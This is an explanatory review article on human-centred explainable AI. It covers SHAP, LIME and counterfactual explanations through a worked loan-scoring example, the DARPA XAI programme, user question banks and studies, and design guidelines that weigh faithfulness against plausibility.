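# Human-centred explainable AI: guidelines, evaluation methods and the conflict with faithfulness

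## What is human-centred explainable AI?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output or how the system behaves in general. Human-centred explainable AI (HCXAI) is the branch of XAI whose practitioners find out what a system's users need to know, can understand and can act on, then build explanations to fit and test them with those users. The branch got its name in 2020 and has had its own workshop since 2021, but researchers were already writing explanations for users of medical software in the 1970s.

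Users can want very different things from the same system. A bank's data scientist looks for faults in a credit model, while a loan officer has to decide whether to follow its recommendation on one application. A rejected applicant wants to know why and whether they can do anything about it. An explanation that helps the data scientist may be useless to the applicant, and rewriting it for the applicant may make it inaccurate about what the model did.

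### Why a trained model's output is hard to account for

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, and someone who asks why the program gave a certain result can read them. In machine learning, the developer chooses the general form of a model, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) traces the opacity of modern systems to this step, because the newer techniques construct models in their own internal representations, which perform well but which people cannot read. A large neural network may have billions of parameters. A parameter need not correspond to a named concept, such as income or reliability, and each output depends on a great many parameters at once.

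This problem is different from secrecy, because a company can keep a simple formula secret or publish a network that nobody understands. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in it and repeat every multiplication, and still have nothing that a refused applicant would recognise as a reason.

Developers have two broad options: use a model simple enough for people to read directly, or train whatever performs best and then explain it with a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. Researchers call the result of the second option a post hoc explanation. Gunning and Aha saw a tension between performance and explainability, since the best-performing methods were often the hardest to explain, but they called their graph of it "notional". Later work in the same research programme found cases in which training a system to produce explanations also improved its performance,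 so the trade-off is at most a tendency.

### The main kinds of explanation

An invented lender will serve as the example. The lender scores each application as follows, with income and debts in units of €10,000, and approves at 40 points or more:

Score = 20 + 8 × income − 6 × debts − 12 × missed payments + 10 if the postcode is in group A

One applicant has an income of €50,000, debts of €20,000, one missed payment and a postcode outside group A. The score is 20 + 40 − 12 − 12 + 0 = 36, and the lender refuses the loan.

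**Directly readable models.** The lender's formula is a model that people can read directly, as are short decision trees and short lists of if-then rules. Such models need no post hoc explanation, at least while they stay small (a formula with 300 terms is readable only in principle). The lender example is useful because we can check any other explanation of the refusal against the formula, whereas a large neural network has no comparable reference.

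A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates these numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The calculation needs a baseline, which here is the average score in the lender's population. The mean income is 5.5, mean debts are 1, the mean number of missed payments is 0.25, and half of all applicants live in a group A postcode, which gives an average score of 60. The refused applicant scored 24 points below this average, and SHAP divides that difference among the four features.

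To do so, it begins with the expected score for an applicant about whom nothing is known, which is 60. It reveals the features one at a time and records how far each revelation moves the expected score. It repeats this for every possible order, of which four features have 24, and averages the results. If the features vary independently, the order makes no difference in a formula that only adds terms, and each attribution reduces to the weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the mean:

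| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Population mean | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 8 | 5 | 5.5 | −4 |
| Debts (€10,000) | −6 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −12 | 1 | 0.25 | −9 |
| Postcode in group A | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Total | | | | −24 |

If a missed payment lowered the score more for people with large debts, the order would matter, and averaging over orders would affect the attributions. Even in the simple case, the numbers are easy to misread. The applicant's income adds 40 points to the score, but its attribution is negative because the average applicant earns more. Someone who does not know the baseline could conclude that the lender penalises income.

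LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each one through the model, and fits a simple model (usually a weighted sum) to the results, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the inside of the original model. Applied to the lender's score, which is already a weighted sum, it would recover the lender's own weights of 8, −6, −12 and 10, or something close to them. LIME would therefore give about 10 for the postcode, where SHAP gives −5. Both figures are correct, because LIME measures the effect of changing the postcode while SHAP measures the applicant's position relative to the average. On a model that is not a weighted sum, LIME describes only the neighbourhood of the one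 application, and the explanation can change with the size of neighbourhood the analyst chooses.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a heat map over the pixels. One image classifier of the 2010s had learned to recognise pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of them. An accurate saliency map for such a picture would be hottest over the tag, so a developer could quickly see that something was wrong.

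A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With €5,000 more income, the applicant would have scored 40 and the lender would have approved the loan. Alternatively, the score would have been 48 without the missed payment, 46 with a group A postcode, or just over 40 with about €6,700 less debt. All four counterfactuals are true of the model, but the formula does not determine which ones the applicant should see, so somebody has to choose. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment but may be able to pay down debt. An applicant shown only the income counterfactual would not learn that the postcode affected the score.

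The lender can also show the applicant how it treated a similar case. A person with the same income, the same single missed payment and a postcode outside group A, but debts of only €10,000, would have scored 42 and received the loan. Such explanations are easy to read, but the reader has to work out alone which difference between the two cases mattered.

A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. The attributions in the table are local, and the formula's weights are global because they hold for every applicant.

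Two standards, faithfulness and plausibility, apply to all of these. Faithfulness (many papers call it fidelity) is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how closely it matches the reasons people would give. "We refused the loan because of your missed payment and your debts" is highly plausible, since a human loan officer might well say the same. It is less faithful than the table because it omits the postcode, which took more points off the applicant's score than income did.

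### From expert systems to DARPA's programme

Early explanation research had less trouble with faithfulness. MYCIN, an early 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by its developers and could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had applied. But users often needed a different kind of explanation. A later system, GUIDON, added teaching rules to MYCIN's medical ones so that students could follow the diagnostic strategy. SOPHIE, a tutor for electronics fault-finding, explained its reasoning in qualitative terms suited to the student's level, although it ultimately relied on a numerical circuit simulator. So some explanations already differed from the underlying computation well before neural networks became common, because developers wanted to help learners.

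Gunning and Aha judge that the early systems did not give users what they needed to understand them, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The systems were also too brittle for real-world problems, and learned models replaced them. By the 1990s some researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did much to make explanation a large research field again in the second half of the 2010s. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams developed systems. A twelfth, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The programme was meant to help end users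 who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of its many alerts to pursue.

DARPA expected teams to use three technical strategies. The first was to use models with a readable structure. The second, which it called model induction, was to experiment on a model from outside and infer an approximate, explainable version of it, as LIME does. The third, which it called deep explanation, was to modify neural networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations alongside their outputs.

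The programme's plan for testing was unusually concrete for its time. Teams were to compare users who received explanations, partial explanations or none, and to include a control condition with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. They were to measure user satisfaction, task performance, trust, and the user's mental model, or what the user believes about how the system works. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. The psychology team was also asked to turn theories of explanation into a working computational model, but it produced descriptive models instead.

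### The complaint of 2017

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued in *Explainable AI* (2017), published the year the DARPA programme started, that most researchers in the field were building explanations for themselves. They borrowed the point from the software designer Alan Cooper, who in his book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. On this argument, the experts who understand a complex model best are poorly placed to judge what would explain it well to anyone else.

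To test the claim, they scanned a reading list of 23 articles that the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had gathered from the research community. They set aside one article, a survey of explanation research in cognitive science, and judged five others to be off topic, which left 17. They checked whether each paper cited research on how people explain things that was based on experiments with people, and whether it derived its own method from such research. Four papers cited such research without building on it, one paper, itself a survey, built on it, eleven did neither, and one was unclear. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, four reported tests on people.

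The scan is thin evidence for a claim about a whole field, and Miller and colleagues call it illustrative. But they had contributed nothing to the list, so they could not have biased it towards their conclusion. They also did not treat a low mark as proof of bad work. The LIME paper got no marks for its use of social science, but its developers had run a series of experiments with people and learned directly from those.

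The article's more lasting contribution was to point to existing research in psychology and philosophy. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. They also tend to judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely the cited cause is to be true. In one line of experiments, people disproportionately preferred simpler explanations to more likely ones. Miller and colleagues recommended that developers use such preferences as criteria for explanations that users would understand and accept. For the refused applicant, that advice favours a single sentence about the missed payment over a table with four attributions, although the sentence describes what the formula did less completely.

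### The human-centred programme

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the programme in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. Their central question was "explainable to whom?" For example, a self-driving car's engineer and passenger need different explanations of the same manoeuvre. They argued that the answer determines what an explanation must contain, what data developers should collect, and how best to convey the reason for an action.

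Their case study used *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. A program had learned to play by trial and error, using only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog. The researchers wanted it to explain its moves in plain English. In the first phase, they collected 225 pairs of moves and spoken reasons from 12 human players, added artificial sentences, and trained a translation network to turn a game situation and a move into a sentence. Then 53 people watched videos of three agents that explained their moves in different styles, and they were most satisfied with the trained network's explanations.

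In the second phase, 60 players supplied more than 2,000 pairs, and the researchers trained two versions. The focused version used only the small area of the screen that the game-playing program used, while the complete version could use the whole screen. Viewers who did not know about this design described the difference between the two styles much as the researchers had intended. When the context allowed, they preferred the more detailed reasons, which helped them form a stable idea of how the agent behaved.

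Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that their method produces the reason a human player might have given for the same move, and that it sacrifices an accurate view of the agent's decision-making for speed. In the second phase, they evaluated the sentences for plausibility and for their effect on viewers, but did not test whether a sentence matched the cause of the move. The complete version could even cite a distant truck that had no influence on the choice. Nothing is at stake in a video game, and the study was meant as a first step in a controlled setting, but this founding case study of HCXAI did give up some faithfulness for plausibility.

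Ehsan and Riedl also warned that developers who want users to trust a system tend to nudge them towards accepting its output, and asked whether a design should sometimes provoke reasonable scepticism instead. Their example was a hospital system that sorts radiologists' cases by urgency, where a wrong ranking can lead radiologists to overlook an emergency patient.

A community formed around these questions at CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. Ehsan, Mara and colleagues proposed the first workshop, held in May 2021, in *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*. They took up the complaint about inmates running the asylum, and asked why a person wants an explanation and where the system is used, as well as who the explanation is for. They expected about 30 participants. The first two workshops together drew more than 220, from over 18 countries.

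The agenda has since changed with the technology. The 2022 workshop addressed explanations used as dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for large language models. Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) devoted the fifth workshop, *New Frontiers of Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, to public-sector AI, the false statements that language models produce, auditing and policy, and the poor representation of the Global South. The sixth, held at CHI 2026 in Barcelona in April, was on AI agents. An agent plans several steps ahead and uses tools with real consequences, so its user has to understand a possible chain of actions and the risks along it. Methods designed to explain a single output do not cover this. The organisers' abstract, *Human-Centered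 Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, acknowledges that their own expanded frameworks also have difficulty with it.

### What the programme added to XAI

Human-centred explainable AI has added few new kinds of explanation. *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 survey by Suffian, Stepin and colleagues, reviewed 75 human-centred papers. Their number grew from five in 2018, with a marked rise in 2022. Of the 49 papers that worked on a concrete task, 37% combined feature scores with counterfactuals, 27% used counterfactuals alone and 20% used feature scores alone. A lender could use these techniques to explain its decision to a refused applicant, and algorithm-centred researchers use them as well.

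Attention to users was not wholly new either, since DARPA had aimed at end users and measured their understanding from the start. Human-centred research was more distinctive in its methods. The book chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says such research helps the field in three ways: it bases the choice of technique on users' needs, exposes the pitfalls of existing techniques and so informs new ones, and supplies concepts for explanations that suit human thinking. The chapter treats explanation as a design problem as much as an algorithmic one, so its approach includes interviewing users and trying out prototypes, as designers do. In their 2021 workshop proposal, Ehsan and colleagues complained that the field had no guidelines for creating explanation technology and made concrete design guidelines one of the workshop's aims.

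HCXAI also expanded its focus from the individual user to the user's organisation. Ehsan and Riedl describe an engineer who buys computing capacity for a company on an AI system's advice. The system can justify its recommendation with past usage data, but the engineer is accountable to colleagues whose services will crash if the estimate is too low. Before acting on the recommendation, the engineer may want to know whether these colleagues endorse it, which even a completely faithful description of the model would not show.

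The programme's early documents are permissive about faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues list correctness about what the model has learned among the measures that evaluators use, but they describe post hoc explanations as justifying an opaque model's decision in an accessible way, without necessarily describing how the model works. The lender's sentence about the missed payment and the debts would meet that description even though it leaves out the postcode.

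## What do people want to know about an AI system's output?

A loan applicant who asks why the lender refused may mean any of several questions, and each has a different true answer based on the lender's formula. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) surveys what philosophers and psychologists had learned about such questions, drawing on more than 250 publications. It emphasizes "everyday" explanation, which covers why a particular thing happened rather than general laws. Few of the experiments it describes involved software. Miller applies them to AI partly because he argues that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the kind of explanation they get from other people.

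### Contrast, selection and conversation

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. People often don't state the foil, though the right answer can depend on which one they have in mind.

Suppose the refused applicant, who scored 36, is thinking of last year, when the lender approved an application that scored 48 and was identical except that it had no missed payment. The answer is then the missed payment. If the applicant is thinking of a friend who scored 42 and differs only in having €10,000 less debt, the answer is the debt. The missed payment can't explain that difference, because both of them have one. If the comparison is with a cousin who scored 46 and differs only in having a group A postcode, the answer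 is the postcode.

A contrast can also make the explainer's job easier. An explainer can show why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider by pointing out the six legs, whereas a complete account would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger. In one experiment, people who had to explain why a robot belonged to a category concentrated on the features that set the category apart, while people who only had to describe the robot listed many more features. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every why-question implies a contrast. They hold that some people are simply curious how a fact came about and need the whole chain of causes.

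Even with a clear foil, there may be too many causes to list. The applicant's most likely foil is approval, and any of four separate changes would have produced it. People in such cases pick one or two causes, and psychologists have studied how. Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only" as a member of his family might. Readers tended to undo whatever had been unusual that day, which was his route home in one version and the time he left work in another. In a similar story, a man arrives home too late to help his dying wife. Most readers undid his decision to stop at a bar rather than the delays he could not control, wherever the stop came in the sequence. In other experiments, people tended to pick recent events and behaviour they considered inappropriate.

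All these tendencies would lead people to explain the refusal by the missed payment. The applicant could perhaps have avoided it, other people disapprove of it, and it is unusual (a mean of 0.25 implies that at least three-quarters of applicants have none). The applicant's type of postcode is neither an event nor a fault, and half of all applicants share it, so a lender that selected causes as people do would leave it out.

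Miller also found that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying explanation unless it comes with the cause behind it. If the lender replied that it refuses most applicants with a missed payment, the applicant could still ask why it does so.

Finally, explanation is social. The explainer fits it to what the other person seems to believe, and that person can ask follow-up questions. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders. Its user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, then how the program counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the animal could not be an octopus. Similarly, an applicant who hears about the debts could ask whether paying off €7,000 would be enough (it would, with a score of 40.2), and then whether their address made any difference. Follow-up questions can therefore fill in what a selective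 first answer leaves out, but only if the applicant suspects that the address might matter.

### The XAI question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned the idea that an explanation answers a question into a checklist for designers, the XAI question bank. (Miller here is Sarah Miller of IBM Research, not Tim Miller.) They listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which question each could answer, using an earlier list of questions that people had asked about software that adapts to its surroundings. They then added questions about a model's training data, output and performance.

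They then showed the questions on cards to 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM and asked what the users of their products had wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the existing categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the remaining 46 because those questions did not generalise to other AI products. The other 24 led to five new forms of question, such as how the system would change over time. The finished bank has 49 questions.

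*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for design teams that includes matching each type of question to suitable explanations. The table below applies this matching to the loan.

| Type | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the lender refuse me? | A feature attribution, a rule that the case fits, or similar refused cases |
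| Why not | Why did I not get approval? | The changes that approval would have required, or typical approved cases |
| What if | What if I earned €52,000? | The new result: 37.6 points, still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | A counterfactual explanation: €5,000 more income, or about €6,700 less debt |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | A range: with any income below €55,000 and all else equal, the lender refuses |
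| How (overall) | How does the lender score people? | The formula or, for an opaque model, its main features or a simpler approximation |
| Performance | How often is the score wrong? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each output, known limitations |
| Data | Whose past loans did the lender learn from? | The source, size, coverage and possible biases of the training data |
| Output | Does the refusal also rule out a smaller loan? | The system's scope and advice on using its output |

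The designers often ranked the why and why-not questions highest. Users of every product asked them, typically after a surprising result, which fits Tim Miller's account of contrast. But many tools answer only part of such a question. One designer complained that LIME might attribute poor expected sales of a pair of trousers to their boot cut, when the user wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell better.

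Performance repeatedly ranked last, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that an accuracy figure would mean much to a lay user, who would have to check the output anyway. Counterfactual questions were also rare, with only three in the collection.

Liao and colleagues interviewed designers from a single company, not users. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the question bank with people using a real system. Twelve art historians spent about 25 minutes each searching museum collections with an image-retrieval tool, on a task from their own research, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. They then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and found 11 questions that it lacked.

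Several of the missing questions were about the interface, such as what a button did. The art historians also wanted to know which museum a picture came from, whether the system was learning from their use of it, and why it displayed pictures before they had searched for anything. They frequently asked who had made the tool, which affected how reliable they thought it was. Twelve people using one tool are too few to show how common such questions are elsewhere, but their questions show that a list based on what algorithms can do had left out some of the first things newcomers ask.

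### Who is asking

Researchers usually divide the audience by role. A **developer** wants to find and fix faults, so needs to know how the whole model behaves, what data it was trained on and how its output changes with the input. In the loan example, the developer needs the model's weights and a record of which borrowers later repaid.

A **professional user**, such as the loan officer, has to act on one output at a time, usually under time pressure. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool that warned supply-chain managers of late deliveries. A manager's next step depended on the cause, because they could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Professional users also need to know how a system tends to fail. Doctors put up with many false alarms from a system that looks for tumours, because missing a tumour is much worse. But another designer could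 not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about how the model worked.

The **affected person** has no control over the system and may see only its result. The refused applicant needs to know which facts the lender used, whether they were correct, what would change the decision and how to challenge it. An **auditor** has to judge the system across many decisions, so one applicant's attributions would be of little use. The auditor needs to know about the ten points for a group A postcode and who lives in those areas.

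The evidence is best for professional users. Liao and colleagues learned only through designers that people in quality-control roles asked about training data and overall logic. I inferred the needs of applicants and auditors from their tasks, and neither the IBM interviews nor the art historians' sessions tested those inferences.

Even among professionals, what people want to know depends on more than their role. In the IBM interviews, questions about data and output came up mostly when people started using a system, and why-questions mostly after something odd had happened. The 2021 paper by Liao and colleagues describes a hospital project to predict emergencies such as unplanned admissions, in which nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One of them, who had long experience with AI systems, asked 12. She wanted to know a patient's main risk factors and what had worked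 for similar patients, but also which model the developers had chosen and the demographics of the training data. The last two sound like an auditor's questions, but she asked them because she was responsible for the patient and wanted to know when to rely on her own experience rather than the system.

### What people would do with the answer

An explanation can answer a person's question accurately without giving them anything to act on, so Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked which information people would act on, and how. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system's advice to choose drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses of different levels. Both groups talked through a mock-up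 of the screen.

The researchers used the transcripts to compile a catalogue of 12 categories of information and 60 actions. Thirteen of the actions, such as correcting an error in the data, take place within the AI system. Another 17, such as consulting a colleague, take place outside it. The remaining 30 are mental, such as recognising an option or comparing the output with one's own knowledge.

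Some entries resemble ordinary XAI. One doctor wanted the system to connect a patient's age and abnormal glucose level to the drugs it recommended, and doctors and teachers used such information to identify options and discuss them with other people. Other entries have little to do with the model:

- **Cross-references** to trusted sources were the most frequently mentioned category. Doctors wanted to check a recommendation against practice guidelines or the medical literature, and teachers wanted state standards and averages.
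- **Qualifications** covered the people behind the system and its other users. A doctor said that a rejection of the AI's recommendation by a pain specialist would carry different weight from one by a third-year resident.
- **Pathways for support** included how soon help would come. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes, and a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system.
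- **Consequences for other people** included the price of a drug, which one doctor wanted to see beside the recommendation to judge whether the patient could afford to keep taking it.

A feature attribution and a counterfactual would cover only two of the 12 categories: how the person's data relate to the output, and what output other data would have led to. One teacher responded to an accuracy figure of 95% by asking what happened to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

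Professionals saw a mock-up rather than a working system, so the study shows only what they say they would do. The mock-up may also have helped cross-references rank first, since many participants relied heavily on its search bar, which linked to research papers and standards. The study also defines actions broadly. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, against 200 within the system and 270 outside it, and the mental ones include trusting the system more. A doctor who gave that answer admitted that it was hardly an action. Changes of belief do affect what people do later, but under this definition a developer could claim that almost any explanation is actionable.

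### Explanations that people do not want

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a position paper for the HCXAI workshop at CHI 2026, criticises researchers for taking it for granted that people are eager for explanations, as the applicant has been so far. It relies on a framework by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people estimate, before they look at information, whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. They tend to seek the information if the estimate is positive, avoid it if it is negative, and be indifferent if it is zero.

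A person refused a loan may leave the lender's letter unopened because they expect to read about their failings, even if it describes the one change that would get them the loan. Another may ignore it because they believe nothing can be done.

People also make these estimates badly. Those who overestimate their control over events may ask for explanations they cannot use. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine someone who repeatedly asks a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, as if understanding the prediction would help prevent the outcome. People who trust automation too much, by contrast, assume the system is right and see no reason to check. Optimists skip warnings about risk, and people who overestimate how much bad news will upset them avoid it. Long-standing users may think they already know how the system works, and others read only what supports their opinion.

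The psychological biases are well documented, but the paper has no new data on how often they affect people who use AI explanations. The framework can also fit nearly any result, because an illusion of control would make users too interested in an explanation, while automation bias would make them not interested enough. Researchers would have to measure both biases before they could predict what a particular user will do. The paper's practical point is more convincing. An AI agent that explains every step of a long task may give users so much to read that they can't finish the task or spot the step that needs attention.

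### From the question to the explanation

If users keep asking something, they probably need information they are not getting, and their questions are better evidence of this than a developer's guess. But they may also need information they don't ask for. A loan applicant who doesn't know that the lender uses postcodes, for example, will not ask about them. In the hospital project, participants' experience with AI affected the number and range of their questions. Liao and colleagues suggest that demand for counterfactual explanations might grow once people know they exist.

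How researchers collect questions also affects what they find. IBM's designers, looking back on products they knew well, ranked why-questions highest, while art historians facing an unfamiliar screen wanted to know what the buttons did. Sipos and colleagues argue that a need counts even if the field has no ready method for meeting it, but a design team that starts from a list of available methods can easily miss such a need.

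The wording of a question also doesn't always reveal what would help. One IBM designer, who worked on a system that supports treatment decisions, said that doctors dislike an AI system that presents its reasoning on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that they already know how to choose a treatment but need help with everything around the decision. When a doctor asks why the system recommends a drug, published evidence about similar patients may be more useful than an explanation of the model. That evidence can justify the recommendation without describing how the system reached it, so the screen should make clear whether it is showing supporting evidence or the system's reasoning.

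The person explaining a decision may have different aims from the person asking about it. Tim Miller accepts that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing explanation might sometimes matter more than the true cause. A loan applicant who wants to understand a refusal has no reason to agree. Users' questions are a good guide to what an explanation should put first and how much detail it needs, but not to what the lender may leave out. Few applicants would think to ask whether their postcode affected the decision, and fewer still could move house to change it, yet it may be the part of the decision they would most want to contest.

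## What do the published design guidelines say?

Developers can consult hundreds of published recommendations on how to explain an AI system's decisions. Researchers who test explanations with users often end their papers with a list of design principles, and technology companies publish lists too. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) contains 18 guidelines, three of them directly about explanation: a designer should make clear what the system can do, how well it can do it, and why it did what it did. Forty-nine design practitioners tried the guidelines out on 20 popular products. The trial tested whether practitioners could apply the guidelines, but not whether following them made a product better for its users.

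These guidelines are voluntary, unlike regulators' requirements, and they leave most decisions open. A lender that follows Microsoft's advice knows that it should give the applicant a reason, but not whether the reason has to include the applicant's postcode.

### What 35 papers recommend

Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, looked for what the researchers' lists have in common. They suspected that many authors were repeating each other without knowing it. For example, one group recommended traceable explanations without citing an earlier paper that made the same recommendation.

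The researchers searched the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers in English published before November 2023. The search returned 592 results, and after removing duplicates and screening titles, they read 220 papers. Sixty-two of these offered design principles, and 35 presented their principles as specific to human-centred explanation. The researchers extracted 246 principles from these 35 papers, then split every principle that combined several recommendations, which brought the total to 330. For example, "timely and adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder" became one principle about timing and another about adaptation.

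The first author sorted the principles by subject, a method called content analysis, and revised the categories with the co-authors. They ended up with 43 categories, or codes, in four areas:

| Area | Principles | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The people and their situation | 54 | Users' knowledge and biases, their task, the wider organisation |
| The design process | 51 | Whether anyone needs an explanation, involving users, testing |
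| The content of explanations | 137 | Important features, similar cases, confidence, the system's limits |
| Characteristics of the result | 88 | Adaptability, simplicity, accuracy |

A second coder, who had not seen the first author's results, then assigned all 330 principles to the 43 codes. The two coders' agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which was above the researchers' minimum of 0.61. The second coder knew human-computer interaction but not explanation algorithms, and the two often disagreed about matters such as what counted as feature importance. Another pair of coders could easily assign a few principles differently, so a difference between seven and eight principles means very little.

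Hughes and colleagues also did not search for "guidelines" or "interpretable machine learning", so they may have missed relevant papers that used those terms. Their cut-off date excludes nearly three years of later work, when the field's workshops turned to language models and AI agents. Fifteen of the 35 papers are about healthcare.

### A definition and ten characteristics

Hughes and colleagues used the results to redefine HCXAI as a design process that supports users' understanding of an AI system through interactions suited to the context. Explanation algorithms and the involvement of users and other stakeholders help with this. On this definition, an explanation emerges as a person interacts with the system, rather than being a fixed text. An applicant's follow-up questions and the lender's answers would be part of the explanation.

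The definition also lists ten characteristics, which are the ten codes in the fourth area. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

| Characteristic | Principles | What the designer should do | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | 15 | Fit the explanation to each user's needs and preferred level of detail | Give the applicant the main reasons and let the loan officer open the full attributions |
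| Appropriately simple | 13 | Match the wording, length and assumed knowledge to the audience | Write "points lost for debts", not "negative attribution" |
| Traceable | 10 | Show the evidence and steps that led to the result | Show how the applicant's data produced 36 points |
| Interactive | 8 | Let users request more information and respond to what they see | Let the applicant enter a different income and see the new score |
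| Time sensitive | 8 | Explain at the point where the user needs it, using current data | Show the reasons to the officer before the refusal goes out |
| Accurate | 8 | Give a correct and complete account that is true to the model | Include the postcode |
| Consistent | 7 | Keep the format recognisable and the output reliable | Use the same layout and baseline for every applicant |
| Controllable | 7 | Leave the user in charge of the system | Let the officer overrule the refusal |
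| Conversational | 7 | Allow follow-up questions and corrections | Let the applicant report a payment wrongly recorded as missed |
| Understandable | 5 | Make the result and its implications clear to people who do not know machine learning | Explain that the applicant may apply again |

The researchers accept that some systems cannot or should not have all ten, so their definition requires an explanation to have only "one or more" of them. That requirement is very easy to meet. The lender's one-sentence letter about the missed payment and the debts would qualify because it is simple and understandable, even though it leaves out the postcode.

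### What the counts can and cannot show

Forty-two percent of the principles concern the content of explanations, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that the field has concentrated more on XAI than on being human-centred. Eleven principles call for involving users and other stakeholders in the design, but only seven call for evaluation.

The characteristics of adaptability and simplicity have 28 principles between them, while accuracy has eight. The accuracy code covers correct content and completeness as well as truth to the model, so probably fewer than eight of its principles are about faithfulness itself. But some of the ten principles on traceability concern how the model reached its result, which is also a matter of faithfulness. Overall, the 35 papers contain more guidance on fitting explanations to people than on faithfulness.

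These numbers do not measure importance, because papers with longer lists influence them more. One literature review supplied 42 of the 330 principles, and the four longest lists supplied 107, while more than half of the papers supplied seven or fewer each. The same advice can also be counted more than once, because thirteen papers drew their principles from earlier literature.

The totals also depend on how the researchers divided the material. A sentence that recommends timely and adapted explanations counts twice. Simplicity has 13 principles, but it would have 22 if it were merged with the codes for understandability and cognitive load. Authors may also leave out what they consider obvious, such as that a lender's letter should give the real reasons for its decision. A letter that gives the wrong reasons fails no matter how well it suits the reader.

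### Where the guidelines conflict

Anderson and colleagues, whose 2020 paper is among the 35, give designers the principles "be complete" and "do not overwhelm the user". The lender can follow both because its formula has only four features, which all fit in a short letter. A lender with a 300-term formula would have to leave most of the terms out, and neither principle helps it choose which.

A common compromise is to start with a simple explanation and provide more detail on request. This works only for users who know what to request, and few applicants would think to ask about their postcode. The first screen should therefore at least name every kind of information that counted against the applicant, and the second can give the figures.

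Adaptability can conflict with consistency. Suppose two applicants with identical data choose different settings, and one receives a letter about a missed payment while the other receives one about debts and a postcode. If they compare letters, they could reasonably conclude that the lender treated them differently. The lender can avoid this by adapting the wording and detail while deriving every version from the same attributions. Under other principles, explanations should be familiar to users, but designs should also challenge users' habits. Hughes and colleagues reconcile these by arguing that a stable format makes an unusual result easier to notice.

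Designers also have to decide how much users should trust the system. Some of the principles aim to increase trust, while eight encourage users to question what they see. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) draws design goals from 65 user studies, and the same tension appears there. For people with little experience of AI, the goals include responsible use, acceptance and usability. These can conflict, since a loan officer who stops checking refusals has accepted the system but is not using it responsibly. Data experts use machine learning for analysis and decisions. Their goals concern performance, meaning how well the person and the system work together and complete the task, so a screen that satisfies one group may do little for the other.

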